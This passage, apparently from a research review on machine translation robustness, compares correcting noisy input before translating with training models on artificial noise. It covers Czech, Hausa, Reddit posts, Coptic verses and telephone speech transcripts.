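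Correcting the text first worked better than noise training for labelling grammatical features and finding names, as Náplava and colleagues had expected. These tasks have much less training data than translation, and training on a small dataset has to stop after a few passes to avoid overfitting. That leaves little time to learn both the task and how to handle errors. A large translation model has enough data to learn both together, and its output doesn't depend on a single correction made before translating.

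The neural corrector that Peters and Martins tested did little harm on clean text, where it lowered scores by at most 0.11 COMET points. On Reddit posts, it lowered the average score but still improved 29.2% of Tower's translations, while making 34.5% worse. Choosing the best of three translations for each post, one from the original and two from corrected versions, would have raised the average by 0.94 points. A real system couldn't choose this well because it wouldn't have the reference translations used to make the choice, but selective correction clearly has some potential.

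*Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) edits scanned text selectively by letting a language model rewrite it and then accepting or rejecting the changes block by block. *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness* (2021) instead trains a model to translate and correct errors at the same time.

How much a spelling checker helps also depends on the language. Belinkov and Bisk found that one added roughly five BLEU points or more in French and German, where it often suggested only one correction. In Czech, it often suggested many word forms, and choosing among them would have required a good grasp of the grammar.

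Recent language models can still benefit from correction in languages with less training text. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) added artificial writing errors to Hausa sentences and had GPT-5.1 translate them into English. BLEU fell from 33.3 to 24.47, and automatic correction raised it to 27.26, recovering about a third of the loss. Some corrections changed the sentence's meaning. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on noise, so the Czech study remains the better guide to choosing between correction and training on noise. That study dates from 2021, so a developer with a current model should repeat the comparison.

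### Why matched noise worked for Coptic and failed for telephone speech

When every test verse was corrupted, both Coptic models did best if every training verse was corrupted too. Sperber and colleagues found the opposite in telephone speech, where training noise close to the recogniser's error rate gave poor translations, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Telephone speech | Coptic verses |
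|---|---|---|
| What the noise level counts | Edits per source word | Share of verses corrupted |
| Typical error in training | A word vanishes or a random word appears | A letter vanishes, moves or becomes a look-alike |
| Errors in the test | Real recogniser output | Output of the training program |
| Model before noise training | Small recurrent network trained on 138,819 sentences | Large pre-trained transformer |

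The two studies measure noise in different units, so "100%" in one isn't more than twice "40%" in the other. Converting the units makes the results look less contradictory but doesn't remove the conflict. At the highest levels, the Coptic program damages about half of all five-letter words, while the telephone program removed or replaced about 27% of words. The Coptic models therefore handled a larger share of damaged words.

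A more convincing explanation is that a wrong letter destroys much less information than a wrong word. Karpukhin and colleagues used a small model with no pre-training, and heavy letter noise still improved its translations of text with real misspellings. Such noise can therefore help without pre-training, and even when the test errors differ from the training noise.

Pre-training may matter more when whole words are wrong. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Clean and Noisy Speech Transcripts*, Di Gangi, Enyedi and colleagues (2019) adapted an already strong translation model to real recogniser output. The adapted model translated such transcripts better but clean text slightly worse. Using both clean and noisy versions of the same data gave the best results on both. Sperber and colleagues' much weaker model got worse after fine-tuning on real transcripts alone. The difference could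 be due to the stronger model, the clean examples or a better recogniser.

The type of task may also matter. When Náplava and colleagues varied the training noise for a system that labels words with grammatical features, the best amount was close to the amount in the test data for all four groups of Czech writers. Sperber and colleagues suspected that their decoder relied on its own previous words when the input was unreliable, but the labeling system can't do this because it doesn't write sentences.

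Earlier training may also have helped Helsinki with some damaged verses, because it included a different Coptic version of the New Testament, the source of all four test books. Hiero didn't have this advantage and showed the same pattern, so familiarity with the text is unlikely to be the main reason.

A direct test would repeat the Coptic grid using random words as the noise instead of look-alike letters. If training on fully corrupted verses still gave the best results on fully corrupted tests, the likelier explanation would be pre-training or the identical test errors. If it no longer did, loss of information would be the likelier explanation.
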